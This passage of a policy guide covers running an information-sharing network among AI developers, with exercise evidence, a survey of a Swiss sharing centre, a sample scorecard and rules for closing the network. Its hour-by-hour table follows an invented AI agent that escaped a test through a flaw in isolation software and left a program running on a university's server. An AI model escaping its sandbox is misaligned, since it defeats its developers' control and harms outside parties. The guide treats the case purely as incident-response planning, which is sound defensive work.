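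GÉANT, the association of European research networks, distinguishes five levels of test, from checking that an email doesn't bounce to finding out whether a team can investigate an incident. AARC Community (2020), a group that works on security policy for research computing, notes that organisers usually run simple tests once or several times a year and complex ones less often. A monthly phone call takes minutes, and the desk can sometimes use it to ask a question that only a trained officer could answer, such as where they would search for an unfamiliar server name.

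On 19 March 2026, ten European research-network organisations and more than 150 people spent a day rehearsing a shared crisis. *How we worked together during a crisis* (Luyten and Schumacher, 2026) reports that the security teams shared information quickly, but most operational teams tried to solve the problem before escalating it, which delayed sharing. Managers at different organisations hardly talked to one another. Some spokespeople also lacked information because of gaps between technical and communications staff, according to GÉANT's *Testing crisis communications under pressure* (2026). These are the organisers' own assessments. Preparation took about ten months, so an AI network should start with a two-hour tabletop exercise.

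The low-stakes exchanges are easiest to neglect because nothing goes wrong when members skip one. The best evidence on them is a survey of the Swiss national sharing centre, to which 262 of its 424 members replied. Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues (2019), in *To share or not to share*, found that members who expected help in return shared more often and commented more on other people's warnings. Those who found sharing laborious did less of both. Members who trusted their colleagues' information shared more often, but the hope of a better reputation made no measurable difference. Length of membership made none either once the researchers allowed for the other factors, which suggests that members don't get into the habit just by staying longer.

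The survey covers one centre at one point in time and relies on members' self-reports, so it can't show whether trust leads to sharing or sharing leads to trust. It still supports keeping exchanges short and always replying, even with one line.

### One finding, hour by hour

The table below follows the invented agent that escaped a test through a flaw in isolation software and left a program running on a university's server. The first alarm comes at 9 a.m. on a Saturday, and all the hours are illustrative. The last column estimates how long each step would be delayed if only the arrangement in that row were missing.

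| Hour | What happens | What members must have settled | Hours lost otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A monitoring tool detects a test machine contacting an outside address; the on-call engineer stops the test | The engineer may stop any test without asking | 3 |
| 1 | The engineer sends the desk a two-line note | The deadline runs from the alarm, not from the end of the investigation | 24 |
| 2 | The logs show the program on the university's server; the releaser approves a warning without the method | A releaser or deputy is on duty at weekends | 46 |
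| 2 | The engineer checks the warning against a list of categories that lawyers have already approved | The list and a message template exist | 46 |
| 3 | The developer phones the university and explains which program to delete | The desk can find a stranger's out-of-hours number | 5 |
| 4 | The developer phones the university's national cyber agency; a lawyer starts on any legal reports | The order of calls and the agency's number | 2 |
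| 6 | The software's maker receives the full technical version | Both sides have tested an encrypted channel | 12 |
| 27 | The maker confirms a workaround; the desk sends a technical summary to other developers that use the software | The desk knows who uses it | 10 |
| 27–51 | Those developers search their logs, and one finds an escape it had missed | Staff may search the logs at weekends, and must reply within 24 hours | 21 |
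| 56 | The fix is ready; both developers, the maker and the outside chair agree when to publish | Publication follows the fix unless the chair grants a delay | 72 |
| 72 | The public warning goes out, after known users have had a night to install the fix | Someone drafted it on Saturday | 4 |

The university hears at noon on Saturday if the company has both a weekend releaser and an approved list. If either or both are missing, it hears at about 10 a.m. on Monday, roughly 46 hours later, because the company has to wait for a manager, a lawyer or both to return that morning. A company that lacks both and fixes only one still waits until Monday, and it might wrongly conclude that preparation doesn't help.

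The note at hour 1 is useful even though the engineer knows almost nothing yet. The operational teams in the European exercise delayed sharing because they wanted to solve the problem first, and an engineer with a puzzling log is likely to do the same. The note also lets the desk call in weekend staff before it needs them.

The joint decision on publication could easily take the longest, because it involves several companies and nobody is in immediate danger any more. A default publication date prevents one reluctant company from holding up the others. The exception for flaws that attackers are already using still applies. The university should decide whether the warning names it.

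### Measures and a sample scorecard

Five measures cover most of what the chair needs to know each quarter. A sixth, the share of warnings that come from the largest sender, shows how much the network depends on one member. The scorecard below is for an invented network of 12 members that sent nine warnings last quarter and eleven this quarter.

| Measure | Formula | Last quarter | This quarter |
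|---|---|---|---|
| Median notification lag | Middle value of (time of first warning − time the sender knew) | 14 hours | 9 hours |
| Members contributing | Members that sent at least one finding ÷ all members | 7 ÷ 12 = 58% | 5 ÷ 12 = 42% |
| Warnings acted on | Warnings that led to a recorded change ÷ all warnings | 5 ÷ 9 = 56% | 4 ÷ 11 = 36% |
| False alarms per real warning | Warnings that proved wrong ÷ warnings confirmed | 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 |
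| Time to reach every duty contact | Time of last answer − time of first call | 35 minutes | Not reached (11 of 12 in 48 minutes) |
| Largest sender's share | Warnings from the busiest member ÷ all warnings | 3 ÷ 9 = 33% | 6 ÷ 11 = 55% |

The network should report the median notification lag because a single very late warning can distort an average. One organisation told US government auditors that the FBI had briefed it on a cyber threat about five months after the threat was identified, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023). If this quarter's lags were 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 9, 14, 20, 26, 71 and 400 hours, the median would be 9 hours but the average would be 51.

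The lower median may be due to one fast member, so the chair should check who sent the warnings. If the busiest member sent the six fastest, the median for everyone else was 26 hours, so the rest of the network is slow and may be getting slower. The 400-hour warning merits a friendly phone call to its sender. It may be a developer's admission of its own training mistake, and the network is better off receiving that late than not at all.

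The share of warnings acted on fell from 56% to 36%, which is less alarming than it looks because one more recorded change would have raised this quarter's figure by nine points. Members of the Swiss centre said they commented on only a minority of the warnings they could have. The chair should still ask what happened to the seven warnings that changed nothing. Some recipients may have searched their logs and found nothing, a useful result that the desk should record separately. One false alarm for every two real warnings is tolerable, and having none would suggest that members are waiting for certainty before they write.

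The desk should follow up the same day with any duty contact who never answered, and include them in its response-time statistics. In the eduGAIN test, the typical response time was less than four hours among contacts who replied, but between ten and 24 hours when the 25 who never replied were included.

These measures cover only warnings that members sent. The network learns of unsent warnings only when the chair follows up a member's public failure, so the scorecard should list those cases too. The desk should also log the time of the first alarm, which is when the network's deadlines start.

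None of the measures proves that a warning prevented harm. White House staff told GAO that it wasn't yet realistic to measure the outcomes of the US national cybersecurity strategy, though the auditors thought it feasible for some parts, such as disrupting ransomware. The task is easier for an AI network, which can ask every recipient of a few dozen warnings what they changed. The network should not pay or rank members by their scores, for the same reason that it should not set quotas. Mermoud and colleagues raise a similar concern that people may respond to compulsory sharing with irrelevant or late information.

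### Signs of decay

**Members share only what is already public.** Public material is fine for practice, but a network that carries nothing else is failing. The desk can detect this by recording whether each finding was already public when it arrived. The chair should then ask each member privately for one example of something it decided not to send, and why. If several members give the same reason, such as fear of a particular regulator or a label that lets too many people read a message, the network can change the rule behind it. If members don't trust the whole group, smaller circles for the most sensitive findings may help.

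**Members' own lawyers join every call.** The network's independent antitrust lawyer should be on scheduled calls, but engineers will say less if members' lawyers are listening too. Those lawyers usually start joining after a specific scare, such as a lawsuit or a lapse in the cybersecurity sharing law. The chair should find out what the scare was and hold a separate meeting where the lawyers can revise the approved categories. After that, the lawyers should stop joining the calls. If a lawsuit makes that impossible, the network should at least keep them off emergency calls.

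**One member supplies most of the findings.** Some concentration is normal. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) found in *Helping hands* that only 47 of the 738 people admitted to the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition's submission group contributed anything, and ten of them supplied 90% of the contributions. But depending on a single company is as risky here as it was in the US government's automated feed. The chair should phone the silent members and ask whether they found nothing or couldn't get approval to send it. Members short of time could report by phone and have the desk write the message. If the busiest member is sending trivia, the desk should tell it so.

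If members have no incidents to discuss at a meeting, the quarter may just have been quiet. The desk should cancel the meeting or use the time for an exercise, because people stop attending meetings that waste their time. The call tests should continue. If the public record shows incidents that members knew about but never mentioned, they are bypassing the network, and the chair should ask them why.

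### When to close the network

The COVID-19 coalition faded without a clear end. Activity peaked about ten days after it opened in March 2020. It met online every week until 11 June and planned to meet every two weeks after that, but held no more meetings. A tool that let all members help check submissions arrived in June, after most of them had lost interest. In February 2021 the organisers described the coalition as in "low battery mode". If a safety network fades like this, a company may send it an urgent warning that nobody reads.

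The yearly review should therefore cover whether the network should continue. GAO advises US agencies to check whether their ways of sharing information should be consolidated or retired. An AI network should merge with another body if that body reaches the same people faster and protects findings equally well. It should close if, for two years running, members have withheld serious incidents from it and refused the chair's proposed changes. It should also close if members won't replace duty contacts who fail repeated call tests. A quiet year is a poor reason to close, because the network may still be needed later.

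Members should agree on how the network will close when they join it. The chair announces a closing date at least three months ahead and tells everyone who might send a warning, including cloud companies, evaluators and officials. Any unfinished case goes to a named successor if the sender consents. The limits on using old findings stay in force, and the chair destroys the archive on a fixed date unless a court or investigator has required that it be kept. On the last day, the desk rings every duty phone once more and gives each person the number to call instead.
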